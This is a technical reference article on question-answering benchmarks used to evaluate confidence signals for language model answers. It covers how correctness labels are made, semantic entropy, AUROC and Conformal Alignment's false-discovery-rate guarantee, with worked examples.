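# Question-answering benchmarks for predicting whether people would judge a language model's answer correct

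## What these benchmarks test and what they are made of

A language model is a program that produces text, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers have developed various methods to try to tell the two apart, one answer at a time, without access to the right answer. They usually test these methods on question-answering benchmarks, which are collections of questions that each come with a reference answer, or answer key. The key can be a single answer or a list of accepted answers. Each answer the model gives also needs a correctness label, which marks it as correct or incorrect. A method does well if its estimates agree with the labels. In most of these tests, software produces the label by comparing the model's answer with the key, and no person looks at the answer.

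### One question from start to finish

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) gives an example that illustrates every stage. The question is from the TriviaQA dataset: in the 1972 film *Cabaret*, which club does Sally Bowles work in? LLaMA-2-13B-chat, an open model from Meta, answered "Kit Kat Klub".

The reference answer is "KitKat", and the model's answer is "Kit Kat Klub". Software labeled the model's answer using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for word overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the length of each text. Gui and colleagues count an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.3. "KitKat" doesn't match any of the three words in "Kit Kat Klub", so the score is 0 and the label is "wrong". Another of their questions asks what an orrery was a model of. The model answered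 "Solar system", and the reference answer is "The Solar System". The two matching words make up all of the model's answer and two thirds of the reference answer. The usual formula gives a score of 0.8, so the label is "correct".

A method has to predict the label without access to it, using one or more confidence signals. A confidence signal is any number, computed from the model or its outputs, that should be higher when the answer is correct. Gui and colleagues had the model write 20 answers to each question, tested the first, and measured how closely the 20 agreed in wording and in meaning. They also asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". An alignment predictor, which is a small statistical model such as a logistic regression, then combined these signals into a single estimate of the chance that the label is "correct". The predictor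 is trained on other questions with known labels. The estimate for "Kit Kat Klub" was 0.505.

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty, which is how widely the model's possible answers to a question vary, from confidence, which applies to one particular answer. If eighteen of twenty answers agree, the uncertainty is low, but the other two answers still deserve little confidence. Many studies use either kind of number to predict the label, and this reference calls both confidence signals.

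The last stage is to score the predictions, which is commonly done in one of two ways. The first is AUROC, which measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The second simulates selective answering, in which a system releases only the answers that pass a confidence threshold and withholds the rest or sends them to a person. This is scored by the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong answers among those released, and by power, which is the expected share of all correct answers that are released.

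Selective answering needs a threshold, which researchers set using a calibration set of labelled answers that the predictor never trains on. In the main experiments of Gui and colleagues, 20 per cent of the labelled questions were used to tune the signals, 50 per cent to train the predictor and 30 per cent for calibration, with 500 further questions for testing. The section on such experiments covers how the calibration set yields a guarantee on the false discovery rate. In the *Cabaret* example, the threshold was 0.388 and the estimate was 0.505, so the method released "Kit Kat Klub". That answer was labelled "wrong", so it counted as a false discovery.

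Anyone who remembers the film would accept that answer, so the method's decision was sensible, but the benchmark counted it as an error. One example cannot show how often this happens. However, the same overlap rule also labelled the training and calibration answers, so the predictor was trained, calibrated and tested on whether answers matched the key under that rule.

### Three meanings of "correct"

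Being true, being judged correct by a person, and matching the answer key are three different properties of an answer. Most short factual answers have all three or none, which is why the benchmarks work. "Kit Kat Klub" is an exception because it is true and a person would call it correct, but it does not match the answer key.

An answer can also match the answer key and be false. One widely used dataset gives John Fitch as the first person inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) found in *AmbigQA* that Thomas Edison was inducted in 1973 and Fitch only in 2006, so a model that correctly answers "Edison" is marked wrong.

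Truth and human approval also differ, less visibly, when reasonable people can disagree about the answer to a question. Lin and colleagues mention the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so some people will accept 2018 and others 2017. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) met enough such cases in *Natural Questions* to give them their own category. Four experts reviewed the passages that annotators had picked as answers to Google queries and sorted them into "correct", "correct (but debatable)" and "wrong". A debatable answer could satisfy a reasonable person, though another reasonable person could doubt it. "Wrong" meant that the evidence for the answer was not convincing. A yes-or-no label has no middle category, so a person or program has to count each debatable answer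 as either correct or wrong.

A human label is a correctness label given by a person who looked at the model's answer. Whether it reflects what people would accept depends on the instructions that person followed. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, marked the answers of five systems by hand. They judged each answer against the answer key, and generally did so even when the key contained a factual error. One of their questions asks where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, a novel about teenage gangs. The key is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". One model answered that they live in a poor part of town called the East Side. That is true of the novel, and a reader might well have accepted it, but the human label is "incorrect". Human judgment is a much better test of equivalence than counting words, but a human label in this literature often records whether a person found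 the answer equivalent to the key, rather than whether the answer is true.

A proxy label is a correctness label that software produces in a person's place. The traditional method is exact match, which requires the model's answer to be the same string of characters as one of the accepted answers. Wang and colleagues point out that "Leo Messi" fails it when the key says "Lionel Messi". Thresholds on ROUGE-L are less strict. More recent work often uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether the answer is correct. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which supplies the question, a "ground truth" answer and the model's answer, and asks for a YES or NO based on the ground truth. Such a judge can treat "Kit Kat Klub" and "KitKat" as the same place. If it follows its instructions, it will also mark "John Fitch" correct, because the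 prompt tells it to rely on the ground truth answer.

### What "aligned" means here, and why the tests use questions and answers

*Conformal Alignment* mentions human values in its abstract, but a footnote defines alignment more broadly as "a desired property of an output that may vary with the context". The term describes a single output, not the model's goals or intentions. The user chooses a cutoff and a function that scores an output against some reference, and an output is aligned if it scores above the cutoff. For trivia, the function returns 1 when ROUGE-L is at least 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and the cutoff is 0. For chest X-ray reports, the paper's other application, software reduces the machine's report and a radiologist's report to 14 yes-or-no findings each, and the machine's report is aligned if at least 12 of them agree. The alignment label is only as good as the scoring function.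 Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the X-ray score can differ from human evaluation, and suggest trying their method with real human labels.

Researchers test on question answering mostly for practical reasons, and say so. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), a much-imitated paper on confidence signals, calls question answering a difficult and important use of language models, and adds that ground truth is easier to establish there "without expensive human evaluation" than in a task such as summarisation. Lin and colleagues chose it "for the simplicity of evaluation". They think their methods might carry over to open-ended writing, but doubt that anyone could check the results at scale or say exactly what uncertainty would mean there. The question-answering datasets already exist, they come with answer keys, and the answers are short. Most reference answers are one or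 two words long in the datasets examined in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025).

Ielanskyi and colleagues also list the tests that 14 earlier papers used. The two papers listed with human labels worked on translation and fact verification. Eleven papers used question answering, and the list gives a proxy label for all of them: word overlap, a text-similarity model or an LLM judge. Question answering became popular because it is convenient, and for the same reason these papers used proxies instead of human labels.

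### Who wrote the questions and the keys

Four datasets recur in this literature: TriviaQA, CoQA, the "open" version of Natural Questions, and AmbigQA. They differ in who asked the questions, who answered them, and whether the model is given a text. In a closed-book test, the model gets only the question and has to rely on what it learned in training, while an open-book test also provides a passage that should contain the answer.

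*Conformal Alignment*, by Gui and colleagues, swaps the descriptions of two datasets, introducing TriviaQA as conversational and CoQA as closed-book. CoQA is the conversational dataset, and its questions come with a passage. TriviaQA consists of separate quiz questions, which the model answers without a passage in these tests. The prompts in the paper's appendix use the correct format for each dataset, so the error affects the description and not the experiments.

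Quiz fans wrote the questions in *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017). Joshi and colleagues collected them, with their answers, from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and dropped questions of fewer than four words or symbols. They wanted to test reading, so they then searched the web and Wikipedia for documents containing the answer. This gave 95,956 question-answer pairs with about six documents each, and they also released a larger, unfiltered set of 110,495 pairs. Studies of confidence mostly use the questions without the documents. The answer key uses the quiz site's answer. If that answer is the title of a Wikipedia article, as in about 93 per cent of a sample of 200, Joshi and colleagues also accept Wikipedia's other names for the same thing, though these help only if the scoring program checks them.

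Quiz writers know the answer before they write the question, and it shows. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, observe that such questions often contain hints that a person in search of information would not have included. One TriviaQA question asks what the author of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* called his home in Hollywood. (It was Ozcot.)

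To build *CoQA*, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) paired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to talk about a short passage, with one asking questions and the other answering. The benchmark has about 127,000 questions from some 8,000 conversations, on passages from children's stories, novels, school exams, news, Wikipedia, Reddit and science texts. Most questions make no sense alone. For example, in a conversation about a story of a woman's eightieth birthday, the questioner asks whether she planned to have any visitors, then "How many?", then "Who?". The model therefore receives the passage and the earlier questions and answers along with the new question.

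Answerers in CoQA first highlighted the words in the passage that supported their answer. The interface copied these into the answer box, and the answerers edited them into a natural reply. Reddy and colleagues wanted answers to stay close to the passage's vocabulary to limit the number of possible wordings, which also makes scoring by software less error-prone. They collected three more answers to each question in the development and test sets, which are reserved for evaluation. The new answerers saw the original answer after every turn and tried to guess the next one, so the extra answers are not fully independent opinions. When the passage is a children's story, no outside facts can settle the answer, so a correct answer is one the passage supports.

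The questions in Natural Questions come from people who did not know the answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues took anonymised Google queries of eight words or more that several users had entered, and kept those with a Wikipedia page among the top five results. Around 50 annotators then labelled the pairs of query and page, spending an average of 80 seconds on each. An annotator first decided whether the query was a proper factual question, then marked the part of the page that answered it (usually a paragraph), and finally marked a short answer inside that part, if there was one. One annotator labelled most examples, but five labelled each example used for development and testing.

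Lee and colleagues turned Natural Questions into the dataset now known as NQ-Open. They kept the questions with a short answer, removed the Wikipedia pages, and discarded answers longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words). That left 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing. An answer counts as correct if it equals one of the reference answers after small adjustments such as ignoring capitals. The task supplies no passage, and whoever runs the test decides whether a model may look things up. The reference answers for each question still come from one page returned by a search engine, and annotators had no reason to look for a second answer elsewhere.

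Questions in the test portion had five annotators each, while those in the rest of the dataset had one, and this affects how scores should be read. Suppose, as Min and colleagues do, that an annotator has an even chance of finding a short answer to a given question. With one annotator, the question gets into the dataset half the time. With five, it stays out only if all five find nothing, so it gets in with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. The test portion is therefore harder, because it has more questions on which annotators struggled. But its marking is more lenient, because it accepts an average of 1.8 different answers per question, against 1.2 in the development portion.

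AmbigQA adds plausible answers that are missing from NQ-Open. Min and colleagues gave crowdworkers 14,042 NQ-Open questions and a search box for English Wikipedia. They asked the workers to find every plausible answer and, if there were several, to write an unambiguous version of the question for each. For example, the answer key for "When did *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* come out?" includes both 4 November 2001, when the film premiered in London, and 16 November, when it reached cinemas. Two workers searched independently for answers to each development and test question, and a third reviewed what they found. Each training question had only one worker. More than half of the development and test questions ended up with several answers. AmbigQA is the name of the task and AmbigNQ is the name of the dataset, but many papers call both AmbigQA.

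Even this more careful answer key depends on what its makers count as ambiguous. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) treats a peak, a state and a country as one answer if they give the location of the same tree, and it moved 206 questions from "ambiguous" to "unambiguous". *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) set aside questions that have extra answers only when the rewrite changes the question's meaning.

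## Experiments that rank confidence signals

Some confidence signals come from the probabilities a model assigns to its words. Others come from the text of several answers to the same question, or from values computed inside the network. To compare signals, researchers compute several of them for the same answers, label each answer correct or incorrect, and check which signal best ranks the correct answers above the incorrect ones. Companies that sell access to a model often return only its text, which rules out signals that need probabilities or internal values.

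### How to compute each signal

A language model writes an answer one token at a time and assigns each token a probability, given the question and the tokens so far. The product of these probabilities, called the sequence probability, is the chance that the model writes exactly that answer. Long answers tend to score lower than short ones because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, while ten give about 0.35. The length-normalised form averages the tokens' log-probabilities instead of summing them, and converting that average back to a probability gives 0.9 in both cases. Perplexity, which often appears in these comparisons, is 1 divided by this length-normalised probability, so lower perplexity means more confidence.

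Length normalisation assumes that long answers are no more doubtful than short ones. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this can be false when the accepted answers are very short, as in TriviaQA. In their experiments, normalisation had a large effect on CoQA, which has both long and short reference answers, and no effect on TriviaQA.

To measure P(True), researchers ask the model whether its own answer is true. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each question. They then showed the model these answers, followed by its main answer, and asked whether the main answer was "(a) True" or "(b) False". The signal is the probability the model gives to "a". Their prompt also included up to 20 worked examples marked true or false, so this version needs some labelled answers.

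Verbalised confidence is the confidence level a model writes in its output, either in words or as a number. If the model writes "90 per cent", its answer gets a confidence score of 0.9. This method works with any model that returns text, but the stated figure may not match the probabilities the model assigned to its answer.

Agreement among repeated samples can also be computed from text alone. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. One of the measures from Lin and colleagues compares an answer with every sampled answer and averages the similarities. If an answer matches eight of ten samples, counting itself, and has nothing in common with the other two, it scores 0.8. Similarity can be measured by the share of words two answers have in common, or by an entailment model, a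 smaller program that estimates whether one text implies another.

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers the network computes as it processes text. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of each answer. A probe needs labelled answers to train on and learns whatever standard the labels follow, so they trained one version on labels from an LLM judge and another on ROUGE-L labels. An alignment predictor is similar, but its inputs are usually other confidence signals.

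### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible outcomes. Its formula is H = −Σ p ln p, summed over all outcomes, and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

Entropy over exact wordings treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, for an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two answers, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. This lower figure is the semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about the answer but not about its phrasing.

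Researchers sample several answers and use an entailment model or an LLM to group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Paris" implies that Paris is the capital of France only when it answers a question like "What is the capital of France?"

Suppose ten sampled answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning. Their shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 contribute about 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, for a total of about 0.90 nats. The total would be 0 if all ten were in one group, and about 2.30, the maximum, if all ten had different meanings. This is the discrete form of semantic entropy, and it needs only the text of the answers. The standard form weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to the answers in it.

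High entropy means low confidence, so researchers reverse its sign to use it as a confidence signal. All ten answers to a question share the same entropy score. Lin and colleagues found that measures that score each answer separately were generally better at predicting whether an individual answer was correct.

### How to compute AUROC

Counting pairs of one correct and one wrong answer gives the AUROC. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.2. That makes six pairs. The answers at 0.9 and 0.7 each beat both wrong answers, which gives four wins. The answer at 0.4 beats 0.2 but loses to 0.6. The correct answers win five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (Kuhn and colleagues' definition has the direction reversed, with correct answers getting the higher uncertainty, but their results follow the usual convention.)

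Lin and colleagues also reported a second measure because they found AUROC values hard to interpret. They withheld the least confident answers step by step, recorded the accuracy of the rest, and averaged it over all the steps. A useless signal's score equals the model's accuracy on all the questions, so this measure depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

### The founding experiments

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 and tested it on the open OPT models, with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from CoQA and TriviaQA, and counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.3. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It beat sequence-level entropy, the average word overlap between samples, and P(True). P(True) did poorly, but Kuhn and colleagues tested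 it with a smaller model and fewer worked examples than its inventors had used.

The number of different meanings among ten samples did nearly as well on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.79, but reached only 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the model's samples had an average of 3.89 different meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. Raising the sampling temperature made the samples more varied but less accurate, and a middle setting of 0.5 worked best.

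Lin and colleagues wanted signals that would work without access to probabilities. They tested OPT, two generations of Meta's LLaMA, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on CoQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with 20 samples per question. They also used GPT-3.5 to score each answer from 0 to 1, and counted answers that scored above 0.7 as correct. They checked some of these labels by hand and found about 95 per cent accurate.

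The first-generation LLaMA answered 61 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly. On the accuracy measure described above, the agreement score reached 85 per cent, close to the 87 per cent that a perfect ranking would achieve. Semantic entropy reached 79 per cent and P(True) 65 per cent. When the system answered only the half of the questions with the most agreement, its accuracy rose to around 90 per cent. But with LLaMA 2 on the same dataset, semantic entropy did slightly better than the agreement score. The method of comparing two answers generally mattered more than the formula that combined the comparisons, and comparing answers with an entailment model worked better than measuring their word overlap.

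The largest of these early experiments appeared in *Nature* in 2024. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five datasets: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (life sciences) and SVAMP (primary-school maths problems). They used 400 test questions from each and withheld the passages, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. The models answered in full sentences, which share few words with a short reference answer even when correct. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 to label each answer according to whether it meant the same as the reference.

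Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a trained probe. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training. The discrete form of semantic entropy performed about as well as the standard one.

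Farquhar and colleagues also show how semantic entropy can fail. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the method flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later work has reproduced the *Nature* result in some settings but not in others. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) includes a test of one model on the same five datasets, where semantic entropy again averages 0.79 and also scores 0.79 on TriviaQA. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measured only 0.64 on TriviaQA with the open model Mistral-7B. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*,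 measured an average of 0.58 over three models. These studies differ in their models, labels, sampling and methods of grouping answers.

Hoche and colleagues argue that the comparison of answers is the main weakness. In their test, an entailment model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." A general-purpose text-similarity model erred in the opposite direction, giving an average of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer was correct and the other had the key fact changed.

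They therefore trained a model to recognise factual equivalence, meaning that two answers to a question give the same fact. They sampled answers to NQ-Open questions from one language model and had another mark them correct or wrong. In training, two correct answers counted as equivalent, and a correct and a wrong answer counted as different. They then replaced the comparison step in several existing signals with the trained model and tested the signals on 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of them with questions about images. An LLM judge supplied the test labels. AUROC rose in 120 of 126 cases. For semantic entropy, it rose from 0.61 to 0.73 on average, and from 0.58 to 0.84 on TriviaQA. The best signal with the new comparison step averaged 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best signal with the old one.

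A gain this consistent is good evidence that the comparison step matters, though its size depends on the starting point. The old version of semantic entropy used a small entailment model, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had tried several options and chosen GPT-3.5. The training rule also assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, but AmbigQA showed that many questions in Natural Questions have several right answers. If the answer key accepts two different dates, the model learns to treat them as equivalent.

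Ten sampled answers may also miss some of the meanings the model could produce. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that the discrete form of semantic entropy was usually too low compared with an estimate from 100 samples. They borrowed a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. A standard formula multiplies the number of observed meanings by n / (n − f), where n is the number of samples and f is the number of meanings that appear only once. For groups of 6, 3 and 1 answers, this gives 3 × 10/9, or about 3.3 meanings instead of 3.

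McCabe and colleagues then ranked ten signals by AUROC across five models and four datasets. Allowing for statistical error, any of three signals could have been the best. Two were refined estimates of the number of meanings, and the third was kernel language entropy, a more complex variant of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups. All three ranked above ordinary semantic entropy. A good count of meanings may therefore be enough, at least for models of up to 12 billion parameters, the largest tested.

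All the signals above depend on a single model, which can give the same wrong answer every time. Hamidieh and colleagues added answers from other models. Their signal is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's own answers and those of a group of similar models. Even if one model always answers "Lyon", the signal shows high uncertainty when the others answer "Paris", "Nice" or "Lille". The researchers tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, with labels from an LLM judge. To keep the comparison fair, they took two answers from each of five models for the new signal, and ten answers from one model for ordinary agreement.

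On average, the cross-model signal did better on every task. The largest gains in AUROC were 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and 0.14 on CoQA. The CoQA figure is uncertain because Hamidieh and colleagues used 100 questions per dataset and the models answered 93 to 97 per cent of the CoQA questions correctly, so each AUROC depends on three to seven wrong answers. The HotpotQA figure is more reliable because each model gave about 30 to 40 wrong answers. The researchers also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still not much better than guessing.

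The table gives average AUROCs from three of these comparisons. A dash means that the comparison has no directly matching figure.

| Signal | Farquhar and colleagues: six models, five datasets | *Embedding Semantic Entropy*: one model, five datasets | Hamidieh and colleagues: Mistral-7B, eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | – | – | 0.57 |
| Perplexity | – | – | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
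| Entropy over wordings | 0.69 | 0.74 | – |
| Agreement among samples | – | – | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Trained probe | 0.69 | – | – |
| Cross-model disagreement | – | – | 0.72 |

Semantic entropy beats P(True) in all three columns, but the gap between columns is often larger than the gap between signals. A signal's AUROC in one study is therefore a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. Verbalised confidence is missing from the table because Hamidieh and colleagues tested it only in combination with agreement among samples. One such combination averaged 0.58, slightly below the 0.62 for a plain consistency score. Santilli and colleagues also found that changing the labelling method can change how the signals rank.

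### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the earlier example were divided by ten, the correct answer would still score higher in five of six pairs. A score of 0.7 therefore need not mean a 70 per cent chance of being correct, and a high AUROC does not determine the threshold for releasing answers.

A confidence signal can also have the same AUROC on two sets of questions but very different error rates among the answers the system releases. Suppose a threshold lets through 80 per cent of a model's correct answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones on both sets. If the model gets 90 of 100 questions right, the system releases 72 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, an error rate of 4 per cent. If the questions are harder and the model gets only 30 right, the system releases 24 correct answers and 21 wrong ones, an error rate of 47 per cent.

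A confidence signal can have a good AUROC even when its top-ranked answers are all wrong. If a fifth of the wrong answers score higher than every correct answer and the rest score lower than every correct answer, a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one in four out of five comparisons. The AUROC is then 0.80, about the level of semantic entropy in the *Nature* experiments, but no threshold can block the top-ranked wrong answers without also blocking every correct answer.

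Signals that rely on repeated samples are known to miss errors that a model makes consistently. If a model has learned a false claim and gives it in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily between samples. They explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data was wrong.

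Cross-model disagreement can catch some of these repeated errors. In the 5 per cent of cases where a model's own answers varied least, Hamidieh and colleagues found that other models disagreed more with wrong answers than with correct ones. But comparing models cannot help when they have all learned the same false claim. On TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, the cross-model signal raised the average AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.56. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gain to questions with many valid answers, though misconceptions shared by the models would have the same effect.

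## Experiments that select answers under an error guarantee

Conformal Alignment, which Gui and colleagues applied to the *Cabaret* question, uses labelled answers to set a release threshold that limits the false discovery rate. AUROC does not supply such a threshold. Several later methods extend Conformal Alignment or use it for comparison.

### What the method promises

Suppose a system receives a batch of new questions and releases R of the model's answers, of which V are labelled wrong. Writing E for an expected value, the false discovery rate (FDR) is:

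FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

If C of the model's answers in the batch are labelled correct, power is:

Power = E[(R − V) / max(C, 1)]

The user picks a target, such as 5 per cent, and the method keeps the FDR at or below it while releasing as many answers as it can. The guarantee covers only the FDR, so a system that releases nothing meets it, with an FDR of 0 and a power of 0.

An earlier approach, conformal language modelling, instead produces a set of answers that is likely to contain an acceptable one. Gui and colleagues tried it on TriviaQA. For a question about the name of the brothel in *The Best Little Whorehouse in Texas*, the set contained the right answer, "chicken ranch", along with "miss monas" and two variants of that name. More than 40 per cent of the sets had at least four distinct answers, and the user still had to choose among them. Conformal Alignment leaves the model's answer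 as it is and only determines whether to release it.

### How Conformal Alignment works

The method randomly splits the labelled questions into a training set and a calibration set, and fits the alignment predictor on the training set. The predictor then scores every calibration answer and every new answer. Because the calibration answers have labels, they show how often wrong answers get high scores.

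Each new answer next gets a conformal p-value. If the new answer scores s and the calibration set has n answers, then:

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers scoring at least s) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means few wrong calibration answers scored as high as the new one, which is evidence that the new answer is correct.

For example, suppose four of 19 calibration answers are wrong, and these four score 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. Five new answers score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.20. One wrong calibration answer scores higher than the new answer at 0.70, so that new answer's p-value is (1 + 1)/20, or 0.10.

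Conformal Alignment uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995 for running many statistical tests at once, to decide how many answers to release. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, where α is the target and m is the number of new answers. It then releases the k answers with the smallest p-values.

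| Score of new answer | Wrong calibration answers at or above it | p-value | Limit at a target of 0.2 | Limit at a target of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

At a target of 0.2, the fourth p-value is within its limit and the fifth is not, so the system releases four answers. The top answer's p-value exceeds its limit, but the system still releases that answer because a later p-value is within its limit. At a target of 0.1, no p-value is within its limit and the system releases nothing.

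The same rule has a more intuitive form. For any threshold, the system can estimate the share of wrong answers it would release:

estimated share = m/(n + 1) × (1 + wrong calibration answers above the threshold) / (new answers above the threshold)

Two wrong calibration answers score above a threshold of 0.50. Adding 1 gives three out of 20, which scales to 0.75 wrong answers in a batch of five. The system would release four answers, so the estimated share of wrong answers among those released is 0.75/4, or about 0.19, which is under the target of 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would raise the estimate to 0.25. The method chooses the lowest threshold whose estimate meets the target.

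The threshold therefore depends on the whole batch. If the answer scoring 0.50 had been in a batch with only two others, both scoring 0.20, the system would have released nothing at the same target of 0.2. The threshold can also be low. In the *Cabaret* example it was 0.388, so an answer with an estimated 40 per cent chance of being correct would have passed. This can happen because the target limits the error rate of the released answers as a group, so a few doubtful answers can be released if enough of the others are likely to be correct.

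### Why exchangeability gives the guarantee

Exchangeability means that the calibration questions and a new question could swap places without changing the probabilities. It holds, for example, when all the questions are drawn at random from the same pool.

When a new answer is grouped with the 19 calibration answers, exchangeability means that each of the 20 was equally likely to be the new one. The probability that the new answer is one of the two highest-scoring wrong answers in the group is therefore at most 2/20, or 0.10. It is one of those two exactly when it is wrong and has a p-value of 0.10 or less. The same reasoning works for any number in place of two, so the chance that a new answer is wrong and has a p-value of t or less is never more than t.

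The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses this fact about one answer to limit the share of wrong answers among those released. If the system releases k of m answers, each released answer has a p-value of at most αk/m. The probability that any given answer is wrong and meets that cutoff is also at most αk/m. Across all m answers, the expected number of wrong answers released is therefore at most αk, and dividing by the k released answers gives the limit α. In the example, the cutoff is 0.16, so the expected number of wrong answers released from the five is at most 0.8, and 0.8/4 is 0.2.

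This sketch treats k as fixed, but k depends on the same calibration answers as the p-values, and the full proof has to account for that. Gui and colleagues adapt the proof from a 2023 paper by Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès, who developed the general method, conformal selection, for problems such as choosing job applicants and drug candidates.

The resulting theorem holds for a calibration set of any size, any language model and any bounded predictor, however poor. If the predictor's scores were noise, wrong answers would be as common above a high threshold as above a low one. The estimated share of wrong answers would then rarely meet a strict target, and the system would release almost nothing.

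The theorem needs exchangeability, and a later section covers what happens without it. It also assumes that no two answers have the same score, which adding a little random noise to the scores can ensure. The predictor must not be trained on the calibration answers, because a predictor usually scores its training examples more accurately than new ones. The user also has to fix the target in advance. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) is about versions of conformal selection that relax this requirement.

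### Results on TriviaQA and CoQA

Gui and colleagues used 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and 7,700 from CoQA. OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat generated the answers, and the labels came from the ROUGE-L rule, with a cutoff of 0.3. The researchers ran the method at targets from 5 to 95 per cent and averaged the results over 500 repetitions. Each repetition used 500 test questions and a set of 100, 500 or 2,000 labelled questions.

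The FDR stayed within the target on both datasets, whether the predictor was a logistic regression or one of two methods based on decision trees. It also stayed close to the target, so the method was not much stricter than it needed to be. At loose targets the system could release every answer, and the FDR levelled off at the model's overall error rate. On TriviaQA this was about 50 per cent for OPT and no more than 25 per cent for LLaMA-2.

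At a 5 per cent target on TriviaQA, power was about 0.50 for LLaMA-2 and close to zero for OPT. In a batch of 500 questions, LLaMA-2 would get about 375 right, and the system would release nearly 190 of those along with about ten wrong answers. For OPT, the system would have to find a group of answers that is 95 per cent correct in a pool that is half wrong, and the signals did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough for that. The figures are outdated, since the two models date from 2022 and 2023, but they show how much the usefulness of the guarantee depends on the model.

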